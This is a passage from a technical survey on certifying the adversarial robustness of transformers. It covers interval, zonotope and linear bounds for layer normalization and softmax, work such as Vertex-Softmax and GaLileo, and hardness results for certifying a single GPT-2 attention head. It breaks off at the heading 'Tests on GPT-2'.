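x₁ − μ = ¾x₁ − ¼(x₂ + x₃ + x₄),

which ranges over 1 ± 0.75, or from 0.25 to 1.75. By symmetry, all four centred entries have magnitudes between 0.25 and 1.75. If the verifier knows only these ranges, σ may also lie anywhere between 0.25 and 1.75, and the first output may be as large as 1.75/0.25 = 7.

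The true maximum is about 1.51, at x = (1.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The bound of 7 combines the largest first centred entry with a small σ, and the two cannot occur together. The first centred entry reaches 1.75 only when the input is (1.5, −1.5, 0.5, −1.5), where σ is 1.30 and the output is 1.35. Using the exact range of σ, 0.5 to 1.5, would lower the bound to 1.75/0.5 = 3.5, which is still more than twice the true maximum.

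Plain interval arithmetic does worse, because it already loses precision when it subtracts the mean. In the example, it gives the mean a range of [−0.5, 0.5] and the first centred entry a range of [0, 2]. The lower limit on σ is then 0, so the quotient has no finite bound. This effect is another case of the x − x problem, and the documentation of LeanCert, a library of machine-checked interval arithmetic, includes a warning about it.

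Zonotopes handle the mean subtraction exactly but can only approximate the squares. If a verifier gives each entry of the example its own noise variable and applies the careful product rule described for DeepT, it bounds the variance σ² between −0.19 and 2.38, while the true range is 0.25 to 2.25. Because the computed range includes zero, the reciprocal has no finite bound, so the verifier needs a positive lower bound on the variance from another source.

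### A limit that holds for every input

However much the input varies, no output entry of a normalized token can be very large before the gain and bias. Call the normalized entries z₁ to z_d. They sum to 0, and their squares sum to at most d. If one entry is z, the other d − 1 entries must sum to −z, and their squares then add up to at least z²/(d − 1). Hence

z² + z²/(d − 1) ≤ d, which gives |z| ≤ √(d − 1).

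For four entries the limit is √3, about 1.73, and the token (3, −1, −1, −1) reaches it. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* proves this limit and shows that it still holds with the smoothing constant, since a larger denominator only shrinks the output. In the example, a verifier can therefore use 1.73 instead of 7 with almost no extra computation.

The limit helps much less in wide networks. With 256 entries it is about 16, while a typical normalized entry has a magnitude near 1. Without the condition that the entries sum to zero, the same argument gives √d, so the condition tightens the limit by 13% for four entries, 6% for eight and 0.2% for 256. The limit is also a constant, so a verifier that falls back on it discards the output's dependence on the input and cannot use that dependence to cancel terms in later layers.

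RMSNorm, a simpler variant common in recent language models, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. In the example, the entries and their root mean square both lie between 0.5 and 1.5 in magnitude, so bounding them separately gives an upper bound of 3, while the true maximum is 1.73. The bound is tighter than for the full formula because centring widens each entry's range, but the numerator and denominator still depend on each other.

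### When a token has little variance

The looseness of the bound grows slowly at first and then very quickly. The table repeats the example for different amounts of permitted change.

| Change allowed per entry | Magnitude of a centred entry | Bound from separate ranges | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 to 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 to 1.45 | 2.64 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 to 1.75 | 7 | 1.51 |
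| 0.6 | 0.10 to 1.90 | 19 | 1.59 |
| 0.667 | 0 to 2 | none | 1.63 |

In the last row, each centred entry can reach zero, so the verifier can no longer rule out σ = 0. A smoothing constant of 10⁻⁵, a common setting, makes the bound finite again, but the bound is then 2/√0.00001, or about 632. The linear bounds of Shi and colleagues have the same problem. They bound a square from below with a tangent line, and once the range of a centred entry includes zero, the only tangent that never becomes negative over that range is the constant 0. As the perturbation grows, more entries contribute nothing to the lower bound on σ, so the upper bound on the output rises.

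Whether a change to a token is large depends on how much the token's entries differ from one another. Multiplying the input of layer normalization by a positive constant leaves the output unchanged, apart from the effect of c. *SLaNC* (2024) uses this property to rescale the inputs so that the sums inside the denominator stay in a convenient numerical range. The same property makes verification harder, because the token (0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01) produces nearly the same output as (1, −1, 1, −1), and changing each entry of the first by 0.005 has about the same effect as changing each entry of the second by 0.5.

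Part of this is real sensitivity that no tighter relaxation could remove. Changing each entry of the smaller token by 0.02 can negate the token, which reverses the sign of every output. A failed certificate for a low-variance token may therefore result from a fragile network as well as from a loose bound.

### Removing the division

In 2020, Shi and colleagues dropped σ from the formula, leaving yᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μ) + bᵢ, which is linear and so adds no error to the bounds. They compared the modified models with standard ones, which apply layer normalization after the word embeddings and both before and after the feed-forward part of every layer. The table gives averages under the ℓ2 norm with one word free to change. The last column is the certified radius divided by the distance to the nearest word that flips the answer.

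| Dataset and layers | Normalization | Accuracy | Certified radius | Nearest word that flips the answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | standard | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.4 | 0.13% |
| Yelp, 1 | no division | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp, 2 | standard | 92.0% | 0.002 | 15.5 | 0.016% |
| Yelp, 2 | no division | 91.5% | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| SST, 1 | standard | 83.0% | 0.013 | 15.6 | 0.08% |
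| SST, 1 | no division | 83.2% | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST, 2 | standard | 82.5% | 0.003 | 15.6 | 0.017% |
| SST, 2 | no division | 83.5% | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |

Removing the division makes the certified radius 25 to 35 times larger for one layer and roughly 75 to 100 times larger for two. Accuracy changes by only −0.5 to +1.0 percentage points.

However, the radii of the two kinds of model are not on the same scale. The nearest word that flips the answer is about 15.5 away in every standard model, whatever the dataset or depth, but about 1 or less away in the modified ones. This is probably because a standard model normalizes the word vectors on input, so their overall length has little effect on the answer and training does little to keep it small. As a share of the distance to that word, the radius is several hundred to about 3,000 times as large in the modified models. This may also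 overstate the improvement, because the vocabulary search doesn't check vectors between real words.

Shi and colleagues also trained models without layer normalization. These reached nearly the same certified radii as the modified models (0.447 on Yelp with one layer, and 0.154 with two) and accuracies between 83.0% and 91.5%. Transformers this shallow evidently train well without normalization. Deeper ones often fail to train without it, so the small loss in accuracy would probably be larger in networks with a dozen layers or more.

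Dropping the division may also make the network more sensitive. *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* finds that the local sensitivity of an attention layer is directly related to the norm of its input, and offers this as a theoretical reason why transformers need layer normalization. Standard layer normalization limits the length of every token to √d before the gain and bias. Without the division, token length has no such limit, and doubling the length of all tokens quadruples the attention scores. The modified network is easier to bound, but an attacker may be able to change its output more.

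Bonaert and colleagues measured the 28-fold gain of their 2021 zonotope verifier against another verifier, so it does not show how much harder standard layer normalization makes verification.

### Batch normalization in the competition networks

The vision transformers in the annual verification competition use a different substitute, batch normalization. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the benchmark's designers made this replacement and also cut the number of layers and attention heads because vision transformers are so difficult to verify. Batch normalization also subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, but during training it computes these for each feature across a batch of images, and after training it uses stored averages. The division then becomes multiplication by a fixed number, which the verifier handles like any other weight.

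The two benchmark networks correctly classify 59.78% and 62.21% of clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. These figures don't show how much the substitution lowers accuracy, because there are no matching networks with layer normalization to compare against. The networks also have only two and three layers, and their training included adversarial images, which usually lowers clean accuracy. A certificate for a network with batch normalization doesn't apply to the same design with layer normalization, because switching between the two requires training a new network.

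### Verifying the standard form

Some recent work keeps layer normalization. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) study edits that disable one skill of a transformer and should leave another intact. A skill here is a simple rule that a program can check, such as whether a text contains more opening than closing quotation marks. They want to prove that an edit works for every input in a region of the embedding space, whereas tests would cover only some of those inputs.

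Their exact method uses a linear arithmetic solver, which can handle ReLU networks but not the exponentials and divisions in softmax and layer normalization. For a transformer with both, they used CROWN's linear bounds instead. This model has two layers, four attention heads and token vectors of 64 entries. They perturbed 448 embedding values at once, about nine times as many as the exact solver could handle on simpler transformers. For each claim, they also ran a gradient-based attack to get an upper limit on the true radius.

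| Claim | Certified radius | Radius at which an attack succeeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit removes the unwanted skill | 0.0091 | 0.03 | 3.3 |
| The edit preserves the other skill, first case | 0.0079 | 0.05 | 6.3 |
| The edit preserves the other skill, second case | 0.0098 | 0.1 | 10.2 |

These are sound certificates for an unmodified architecture, with a three- to tenfold gap between the certified bounds and the attack results. Shi and colleagues' bounds for standard two-layer models were much weaker, with an average certified ℓ∞ radius below 0.0005 even though only one word could change. The comparison is rough because Shi and colleagues' models used token vectors four times as wide, and the tasks and embeddings differed.

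The certified radii are too small to cover any actual change of wording. The smallest replacement of one token by another moves the embedding by 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius for removal. Layer normalization also causes the least trouble at small radii, as in the first row of the four-entry example. On a small ReLU network, the linear bounds reproduced the exact solver's radii of 0.5 and 0.0996, which confirms that the program works. Uddin and colleagues warn that this tightness does not carry over to the softmax model, and attribute wide gaps between certificate and attack to looseness in the prover. Their experiments don't separate how much of that looseness comes from softmax and how much from layer normalization.

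Removing layer normalization remains an option in 2026. Uddin and colleagues describe another 2026 work, Somani's *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, which removes it and replaces attention heads with restricted programs before passing the model to a solver.

This difficulty affects some driving networks more than others. Lift-Splat-Shoot consists of convolutional networks with batch normalization, which is linear once training ends. BEVFormer keeps standard layer normalization after each attention and feed-forward step of its encoder, and using an ordinary vision transformer as the image backbone would add more. Each of BEVFormer's six encoder layers normalizes the 40,000 tokens of a 200 × 200 map three times. A verifier would have to bound 720,000 of these divisions per frame, each with a σ that depends on 256 varying entries.

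## Small image transformers: how tightly softmax can be bounded

A transformer without the division in layer normalization still has a division in every attention layer, inside softmax. The denominator depends on the scores of all K tokens, so raising one score increases that token's weight and reduces all the others. A verifier that bounds each weight separately loses this connection. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found the exact worst case for given score intervals and tested it on image classifiers with a single attention layer.

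### What separate intervals lose

By the time a verifier reaches softmax, it usually has an interval [lⱼ, uⱼ] for each score, computed for example with the planar product bounds that Liu and colleagues tune. The weight on token j is smallest when its own score is at the bottom of its interval and all the other scores are at the top:

aⱼ ≥ exp(lⱼ) / (exp(lⱼ) + the sum of exp(uᵢ) over all other tokens i).

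Swapping l and u gives the largest possible weight. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that both bounds are exact for each weight taken alone.

These bounds are not exact for a sum of weighted values. For example, if three tokens have values 0, 1 and 2, the output is a₂ + 2a₃. If every score can vary between −0.5 and 0.5, each weight lies between 0.155 and 0.576. Putting a₂ and a₃ at their lower limits gives an output of about 0.466. No set of scores produces this output, because a₂ reaches its minimum only if s₃ is 0.5, and a₃ only if s₃ is −0.5. The three weights would also add up to at most 0.887, but softmax weights must add up to 1.

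Requiring the weights to add up to 1, as the zonotope verifier DeepT does, raises the bound to 0.579. The first token's weight is then at its maximum of 0.576, the third's is at its minimum of 0.155, and the second's is the remaining 0.269. The bound is still below 0.636, the smallest output that softmax can produce here.

### Curved bounds and their tangent planes

The linear bounds of 2020 and 2021 split softmax into simple steps and enclose each step between straight lines. Each step's bounds are computed from the loose bounds of the step before, so the errors accumulate. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduced this error by keeping the curved functions for as long as possible.

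For the first token, the weight is p = 1/q, where q = 1 + exp(s₂ − s₁) + … + exp(s_K − s₁). Let p_lo and p_hi be the limits on p from the previous section. The reciprocal is a convex function, so the chord between its end points lies above it:

p ≤ p_hi + p_lo − p_hi·p_lo·q.

The formula keeps q exact, so the upper bound is a curved function of the scores. A second version works with log p, which equals −log q and is already concave in the scores, so the upper bound needs a chord only for the exponential that converts log p back to p. Wei and colleagues prove that this logarithmic upper bound is never looser than the reciprocal one, which is never looser than the older linear bound.

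The table compares the bounds for two tokens whose score difference ranges from −2 to 2. It lists each bound's value at a difference of 0, where the true weight is 0.5.

| Bound | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant limits | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Older linear bounds | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Reciprocal version | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Logarithmic version | 0.324 | 0.665 |

At this point the older linear upper bound is worse than a constant because of the tangent line that bounds each exponential from below. A verifier must keep this line from going negative, so over a wide interval the line must touch the exponential near the lower end, where the curve is almost flat. The estimate of q can then fall to 1, which allows the weight to reach 1. Wei and colleagues ran synthetic tests with 128 tokens, a small true weight, and scores that could move by 1 in either direction. The linear upper bound was more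 than 100 times as far from the true value as the constant bound.

Bound propagation still requires planes, so Wei and colleagues use a plane tangent to the curved bound at the midpoint of the score intervals. Like Huang and colleagues' tangent planes for products, these planes are sound but looser than the curved bounds away from the point of contact. Their advantage is that the verifier linearizes the function only once.

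They tested these planes on three classifiers of handwritten MNIST digits, all trained on adversarial images. The percentages below are shares of the first 500 test images, and misclassified images presumably count as uncertified. The last column uses a variant of the logarithmic bound that measures all scores relative to the token with the highest interval midpoint.

| Network | Tokens | ε | Older linear bounds | Logarithmic variant |
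|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 4/256 | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| Small | 2 | 6/256 | 61.2% | 76.4% |
| Medium | 4 | 4/256 | 60.0% | 84.6% |
| Medium | 4 | 6/256 | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Large | 4 | 4/256 | 42.0% | 70.8% |
| Large | 4 | 6/256 | 1.6% | 11.6% |

These networks differ greatly from a vision transformer. A fully connected layer turns the whole image into two or four tokens, which pass through one attention layer and a linear classifier. On a similar model for film reviews, the new planes raised the certified share by at most 2.2 percentage points. The gain evidently depends on how much of the total looseness comes from softmax.

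### GaLileo's single step

*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, AAAI 2024) bounds each softmax weight between two planes, treating the weight as a single function of all K scores, with no intermediate steps. The weight rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises, so its minimum lies at one corner of the box of permitted scores and its maximum at the opposite corner. The upper plane passes through the true maximum. In each direction, its slope is the smaller of the function's slope at that corner and the slope of a chord along the edge of the box. The lower plane passes through the minimum and follows the same rule. The verifier computes only one slope per score for each plane, so the work does not grow exponentially with the number of tokens.

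However, the published rule fails on the three-token example. The first token's weight has a maximum of 0.576, where the rule gives a slope of 0.243 for the token's own score and 0.122 for each of the other two. At the opposite corner of the box, one unit away in every score, the upper plane is at 0.576 − 0.243 − 0.122 − 0.122 = 0.089. The true weight there is 0.155, so the plane lies below the function it should bound from above. The error seems to come from a step in the proof that adds up the scores' contributions as if each score moved while the others stayed at the starting corner.

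The code used in the experiments may apply a different rule, but according to Rezazadeh and Davoodi it is not public, so GaLileo's results are provisional. On language models with 3 to 12 layers, GaLileo's average certified radii were 1.0 to 2.9 times those of the mixed forward-and-backward method of 2020, with similar running times.

Zhang and colleagues also tried vision transformers with token vectors of 64 entries, again without the division in layer normalization. For 100 correctly classified MNIST images, the average radius for a change to every pixel was 0.00068 with two layers, 0.000032 with three and 0.0000098 with four. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the two-layer radius is about a sixth of one brightness step and the four-layer radius about a four-hundredth. Going from two layers to four shrank the radius by a factor of nearly 70, even though the planes may have been too optimistic.

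### The exact minimum lies at a corner

The methods above bound each attention weight and then combine the bounds. Rezazadeh and Davoodi bound the combination directly. Their problem is to find the smallest value of

c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + c_K·a_K

when each score varies independently in its interval and the coefficients c are fixed. In the three-token example, the coefficients are the values 0, 1 and 2.

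They write yⱼ for exp(sⱼ), which turns the expression into a ratio:

(c₁y₁ + … + c_K·y_K) / (y₁ + … + y_K).

With every y but one fixed, the ratio has the form (cy + A)/(y + D), where A and D don't depend on y, and its slope is (cD − A)/(y + D)². The slope has the same sign for every y, so the ratio only rises, only falls or stays constant along the interval. Moving y to one of the two ends therefore never increases the ratio. Repeating this for each token shows that the ratio reaches its minimum at some corner of the box, where every score is at one end of its interval. This is a classical fact about ratios of linear functions, which Rezazadeh and Davoodi credit to Dinkelbach's 1967 work.

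A box for K scores has 2 to the power K corners, which is 65,536 for 16 tokens. The new result is that only K + 1 of them need checking. In Ataei's version of the argument, the output changes at a rate of aⱼ times (cⱼ − the current output) as the score of token j rises. Raising a token's score therefore lowers the output if the token's coefficient is below the current output, and raises it if the coefficient is above. So at the minimum, every token with a coefficient below the output has its score at the top of its range, and every token with a coefficient above the output has its score at the bottom. Tokens with a coefficient equal to the output make no difference.

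To find the minimum, a verifier can sort the tokens by coefficient and check the corners where the first m scores are at their upper bounds and the rest are at their lower bounds, for each m from 0 to K. The example has four such corners, evaluated with exp(0.5) = 1.649 and exp(−0.5) = 0.607.

| Scores at the top | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0.607 + 2 × 0.607) / 1.820 | 1 |
| s₁ | (0.607 + 2 × 0.607) / 2.862 | 0.636 |
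| s₁ and s₂ | (1.649 + 2 × 0.607) / 3.904 | 0.733 |
| all three | (1.649 + 2 × 1.649) / 4.946 | 1 |

The exact minimum is 0.636. Once the terms are sorted, each candidate can be computed from running totals with a single division, so most of the computation is sorting. The 196 tokens of a standard vision transformer would give 197 candidates per query. Rezazadeh and Davoodi checked the method against all corners for 8, 12 and 16 tokens, and the results agreed to within 0.0000005.

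### Why score intervals allow nothing better

Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that, for any coefficients and score intervals, no sound method that uses only this information can give a higher lower bound. A sound method's bound must be no greater than the output for every set of scores in the box. One of those sets is the corner that attains the exact minimum, so the bound can't exceed that minimum.

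Once a verifier has reduced the scores to independent intervals and fixed the coefficients, the sorted corners give the tightest possible bound, so new planes or curves for softmax cannot improve it. They may still help when the verifier needs a linear function to carry through later layers, or when it also tracks how the scores depend on the image.

### From one query to an image classifier

Rezazadeh and Davoodi built the solver into a verifier, Vertex-CROWN, which supplies the solver's intervals and coefficients. CROWN's backward pass produces a linear lower bound on the classification margin in terms of the attention output. Each token's value vector contributes an amount to that bound that varies with the image. Vertex-CROWN uses the smallest possible contribution as the token's coefficient, which is sound because attention weights are never negative. It then solves the softmax problem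 exactly for each query and each attention head, and adds up the results.

For a block with a residual connection and a feed-forward network after the attention layer, they also run ordinary CROWN. This hybrid keeps the higher of the two lower bounds for each rival class, so it never certifies fewer images than CROWN alone.

The table gives the main image results. The hybrid verified the CIFAR-10 models and the Fashion-MNIST models, which classify small grey pictures of clothing. Vertex-CROWN alone verified the MNIST models.

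| Test | ε | CROWN | With exact softmax | Share of which images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0 and 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% | correctly classified |
| MNIST, digits 0 and 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% | correctly classified |
| MNIST, ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% | correctly classified |
| MNIST, ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% | correctly classified |
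| Fashion-MNIST, full block | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% | all |
| Fashion-MNIST, full block | 0.03 | 0.0% | 5.8% | all |
| CIFAR-10 in grey, full block | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% | all |

The rows use different denominators. For MNIST, Rezazadeh and Davoodi ran verification only on images that the network classified correctly, up to 1,000 per trained model for the two-digit test with 16 tokens and up to 500 for the others. For the full blocks, they used the first 100 evaluation images for each of five trained models and counted misclassified images as failures. The Fashion-MNIST network classifies 70.8% of images correctly, so the rise from 5.6% to 14.0% corresponds to a rise from about 8% to 20% of correctly classified images. The grey CIFAR-10 network classifies only 34.6% of images correctly.

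The largest gains come from the easiest task, telling a 0 from a 1, which involves a single margin and which the 16-token network does correctly 99.2% of the time. With ten digits, the verifier must prove nine margins positive for every image. The exact solver raised the average lower bound at ε = 0.03 from −30.8 to −7.4, but most images are still far from being certified.

The gain also depends on the radius. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.01, the hybrid improved the bound for only 31% of the correctly classified images, and the certified rate rose from 45.6% to 48.4%. At ε = 0.02, it improved the bound for 99.7% of those images. Wide score intervals make the usual softmax relaxation very loose, so an exact solution helps most at radii where ordinary CROWN certifies few images.

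Rezazadeh and Davoodi ran attacks in a separate synthetic test of how the method performs with more tokens. They generated 600 attention problems for each number of tokens at ε = 0.02 and compared the exact solution with the logarithmic bounds of Wei and colleagues. The rates include all 600 problems. The last column is the average margin after the best attack, calculated from the reported lower bounds and gaps.

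| Tokens | Certified, logarithmic bounds | Certified, exact softmax | Average lower bound, exact softmax | Average margin under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.8% | 18.0% | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 2.3% | 5.3% | −0.34 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0% | 0.7% | −0.43 | 0.09 |
| 32 | 0% | 0% | −0.47 | 0.07 |
| 128 | 0% | 0% | −0.53 | 0.01 |

The certified rate falls to zero by 32 tokens, partly because the bounds are loose and partly because the margin shrinks. From 4 tokens to 128, the gap between the lower bound and the attack result grows only from 0.46 to 0.54, while the margin falls almost to zero. In these generated problems, adding tokens therefore makes certification harder for any verifier. Trained networks need not behave this way. On the two-digit MNIST test, the model with 49 tokens had a higher certified rate than the one with 16, although the two models also differ in patch size and training.

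### Compared with tuning and splitting

Rezazadeh and Davoodi also compared their exact softmax with α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes of its linear bounds, and with a branch-and-bound verifier limited to 600 seconds per problem. On 24 small synthetic attention problems with four tokens, vectors of 16 entries and ε = 0.05, the exact softmax certified 15, and the other two certified 12 each. The exact softmax took 0.03 seconds per problem, α-CROWN 1.5 seconds and branch and bound 268 seconds. With vectors of 32 entries and ε = 0.03, the exact softmax certified 12 of 24 problems, α-CROWN 6 and branch and bound 7.

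Vertex-CROWN does not always outperform α-CROWN. On an attention layer with a residual connection, α-CROWN certified 41.0% and Vertex-CROWN 33.7% at ε = 0.03, but at ε = 0.05 α-CROWN certified only 6.7% and Vertex-CROWN 16.3%. Tuned slopes can exploit connections between scores and values that the exact solver does not use, and this seems to matter more when the score intervals are narrow.

The speed advantage also shrinks when other layers follow the attention. On a full MNIST block, the hybrid took 1.13 seconds per image and ordinary CROWN took 0.11. Sorting and checking the corners took an estimated 0.0002 seconds, and most of the rest went into computing the score intervals, the coefficients and the bounds for the later layers.

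These certificates use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could turn a slightly negative bound into a positive one. On the 500 Fashion-MNIST images at ε = 0.02, no bound fell between 0 and 0.0001, so rounding is unlikely to have produced a wrong certificate there.

### What the intervals leave out

The optimality proof applies to verifiers that keep only coefficients and score intervals. A verifier that keeps more information, such as how scores move together, can do better. Suppose a perturbation in the three-token example adds the same vector to every key while the query stays fixed. All three scores then change by the same amount, so the softmax weights don't change and the output is always 1. The score intervals alone still allow an output of 0.636. Wei and colleagues noted that a verifier can recover part of this information by using tighter bounds on the differences between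 scores where it has them.

Scores also vary together with values. Suppose one token has a value between 0.5 and 1.5 and a score between −0.5 and 0.5, and a second token has value 0 and score 0. If the first token's score rises with its value, the smallest output is 0.5 × 0.378 = 0.189. If its score falls as its value rises, the lowest value gets the highest weight, and the smallest output is 0.5 × 0.622 = 0.311. The intervals are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only the intervals cannot prove a lower bound above 0.189 in either. Ataei makes this argument in general form and concludes that a more accurate certificate has to connect the scores with the values.

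Vertex-CROWN also minimizes each query's output separately, so its total can combine the worst case for one query with the worst case for another even if no single image produces both. The feed-forward layers after attention need their own relaxations.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi estimated these losses on tiny networks at ε = 0.2, approximating the true minimum with a dense grid of inputs. For a single query, replacing the logarithmic bounds with the exact softmax raised the lower bound by 0.048, and a gap of 0.205 remained, mostly because of the separate bounds on the values. With two queries and a residual connection, the exact softmax raised the bound by 0.168 and left a gap of 0.379. Independent score intervals caused 0.228 of that gap, and minimizing the two queries separately caused 0.151. In a third test, relaxing a ReLU layer after the attention produced a gap of 0.625 by itself.

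These diagnostics fit Ataei's conclusion that softmax is not the main difficulty in certifying attention. The trained networks in these experiments had one attention block and no layer normalization, so the results don't show how much an exact softmax solver would help in the later blocks of a deep network, where the score intervals are already wide.

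## A single GPT-2 attention head: what makes exact certification hard

Ataei argues that attention is hard to certify because it multiplies queries by keys, and supports this with theorems about a single attention head and tests on the language model GPT-2. The paper is a single-author preprint with no journal or conference listed, so its proofs may not have had outside review.

The problem concerns one head with fixed weights that reads a few tokens, each of which may vary within its own set, such as a box or a ball. Projecting the head's output vector onto a fixed direction gives one number, for example how strongly the head favours one answer over another. If hⱼ is the value of token j along that direction, this number is a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ, where the aⱼ are the softmax weights. The task is to find the maximum of this number over all allowed tokens. Earlier sections bounded a margin from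 below, which is the same problem with the direction reversed. A certificate here is any number that is provably at least as large as the true maximum, and its gap is the amount by which it exceeds that maximum.

### Two tokens are enough

A small example shows where the trouble starts. Take a query with entries u₁ and u₂ and a key with entries v₁ and v₂, each free to vary between −1 and 1, and suppose the weights of the head give the first token the score

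s = (u₁v₁ + u₁v₂ + u₂v₁ − u₂v₂)/4.

The second token supplies the query and always has score 0 and value 0. The first token has score s and value 1, so the output is exp(s)/(exp(s) + 1). The output rises with s, so it is largest when s is largest, and softmax adds no difficulty.

The sum in brackets equals u₁(v₁ + v₂) + u₂(v₁ − v₂). For any key, |v₁ + v₂| + |v₁ − v₂| is at most 2, so the sum is at most 2, the score at most 0.5 and the output at most 0.622. A verifier that bounds the four products separately allows each to reach 1, so its upper bounds are 4 for the sum, 1 for the score and 0.731 for the output.

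With more entries, finding the true maximum means choosing a sign for every query entry, which then determines the best sign for each key entry. A query with 64 entries has 2⁶⁴ sign patterns. Ataei proves that deciding whether the head's output can reach a given threshold is NP-hard, even with two tokens, fixed values and no feed-forward layer, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. The proof uses a matrix that Alon and Naor constructed in 2006. From any network of nodes and links, they build a sum like the one above whose maximum is four times the network's maximum cut, the largest number of links that can run between two groups when the nodes are split in two. Finding the maximum cut is NP-hard.

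The first proof alone leaves room for a good approximation, because the outputs for different cuts may differ by tiny amounts. A second theorem removes much of that room. Its score divides the sum by an estimate of the sum's maximum that is accurate to within a factor of 1.785, so the score always ranges over an interval of length 1.12 to 2. At a length of 1.12, the ratio between the two attention weights changes about threefold. With this much variation, an upper bound whose error is at most 0.5% of the output's full range would give the maximum cut to within about 4%. Håstad proved in 2001 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that accuracy unless P = NP, so under the same condition no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee bounds within 0.5% on every such head.

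Both theorems require the tokens to vary in boxes, whose corners encode the cuts. If the two tokens vary in balls centred at zero and the values are fixed, the largest score is easy to compute. Ataei leaves open how hard the problem is for balls when there are more keys or the values vary. The theorems also describe worst-case heads, and trained heads may be easier to certify.

### With the query held still

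If the query is fixed, every score depends on only one token, and the exact worst case becomes computable in polynomial time. The method uses Dinkelbach's treatment of ratios, like the proof for score intervals that Rezazadeh and Davoodi gave, but it lets values vary along with scores. Instead of searching for the maximum directly, it asks whether the output can exceed some number λ. Since the output is a ratio of two sums, it exceeds λ exactly when

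exp(s₁)(h₁ − λ) + exp(s₂)(h₂ − λ) + … > 0.

Each term involves one token, so a verifier can maximize the terms separately and add the results. It then adjusts λ until the total is zero.

Suppose the first token has value 1 + x and score −x, with x between −0.5 and 0.5, and the second has value 0 and score 0. For λ = 0.6, the first term is largest at x = 0.5, where it is exp(−0.5) × 0.9 = 0.546. The second term is −0.6, so the total is negative and the output never reaches 0.6. For λ = 0.5, the total reaches 0.107, so the output can exceed 0.5. The search converges to 0.566, the exact maximum. A verifier that uses only the ranges of the score and the value would combine the highest of each and get an upper bound of 0.934.

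When a token can vary within a box, its possible pairs of score and value form a polygon, and the verifier only has to check the polygon's corners and edges. On a GPT-2 head, the whole computation took a median of 0.13 seconds. The verifier also returns an input that reaches the maximum, so it can be used for both certification and attack.

The same idea solves word substitution for one head. If each token may be replaced only by words from an explicit list, a verifier can solve one fixed-query problem per candidate query, so the work grows with the length of the lists rather than the number of possible sentences. The fixed-query case is also relevant to some bird's-eye-view networks, whose map queries start as learned constants.

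### How the gap shrinks with the radius

For a varying query over boxes, a fast verifier must leave some gap, and Ataei classifies certificates by how fast that gap shrinks with the perturbation. When the radius halves, the gap roughly halves for a first-order certificate and falls to about a quarter for a second-order one. The output's range also halves. A first-order certificate therefore overestimates the worst case by a fixed fraction of that range however small the radius, while a second-order certificate becomes nearly exact as the radius shrinks.

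If x in the last example varies by only 0.05 in either direction, the true maximum is 0.512 and the output varies over a range of 0.025. The bound from separate ranges is 0.538, so its error is still slightly larger than the output's entire range.

Ataei connects the scores with the values, and so reaches second order, by using a semidefinite program, an optimization problem over matrices that standard solvers handle in polynomial time. The program has a separate variable for every product of two quantities drawn from the token changes and attention weights. It requires only that the expression standing for the square of any weighted sum is never negative, because forcing the variables to be true products would make the problem hard again.

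This weaker requirement already helps in the four-product example. The squares

(u₁ − (v₁ + v₂)/√2)² + (u₂ − (v₁ − v₂)/√2)²

add up to at least zero. Multiplying out shows that the sum of the four products is at most (u₁² + u₂² + v₁² + v₂²)/√2, which is at most 2√2, or about 2.83. The true maximum is 2 and the separate bounds give 4.

For softmax, the program uses the logarithm of each attention weight. It represents the exponential exactly from below and bounds it from above with a chord. Over an interval of width w, the chord lies above the curve by at most w²/8 times the curve's maximum, so this error also shrinks quadratically. The error can raise the bound only through tokens whose value can exceed the head's output, since extra attention on a low-valued token lowers the output. Ataei proves that the full certificate is second-order and that this order cannot be improved for this relaxation.

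### What separate bounds lose

CROWN and its successors bound each nonlinear operation separately, above and below, with linear functions. In the four-product example, any plane that lies above u₁v₁ must be at least 1 at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Its value at the centre is the average of its values at those corners, so it is at least 1 there, although the true product is 0. The same holds for the other three products, so the four planes add up to at least 4 at the centre, whatever slopes the verifier chooses.

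Ataei generalizes this to the curved part of any computation, meaning what remains after subtracting its best linear approximation at the original input. A verifier that treats operations one at a time adds up their separate maxima, but the true worst case is their joint maximum. Tuning the slopes can't remove the resulting excess in a single layer, and under a mild condition it can't remove its leading part in deeper networks.

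The variance inside layer normalization is an extreme case. If a 768-entry token moves within a ball of radius ρ, the squared movements of its entries sum to at most ρ². A verifier that bounds each squared entry separately allows nearly ρ² for every entry, so it overestimates the variance's quadratic part by a factor of 767. For a box, in which all entries can reach their limits together, the factor is just under 4, because each centred entry can reach almost twice the size that all of them can have at once. A box is closer to a pixel perturbation, so 767 overstates the problem for images.

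### Tests on GPT-2

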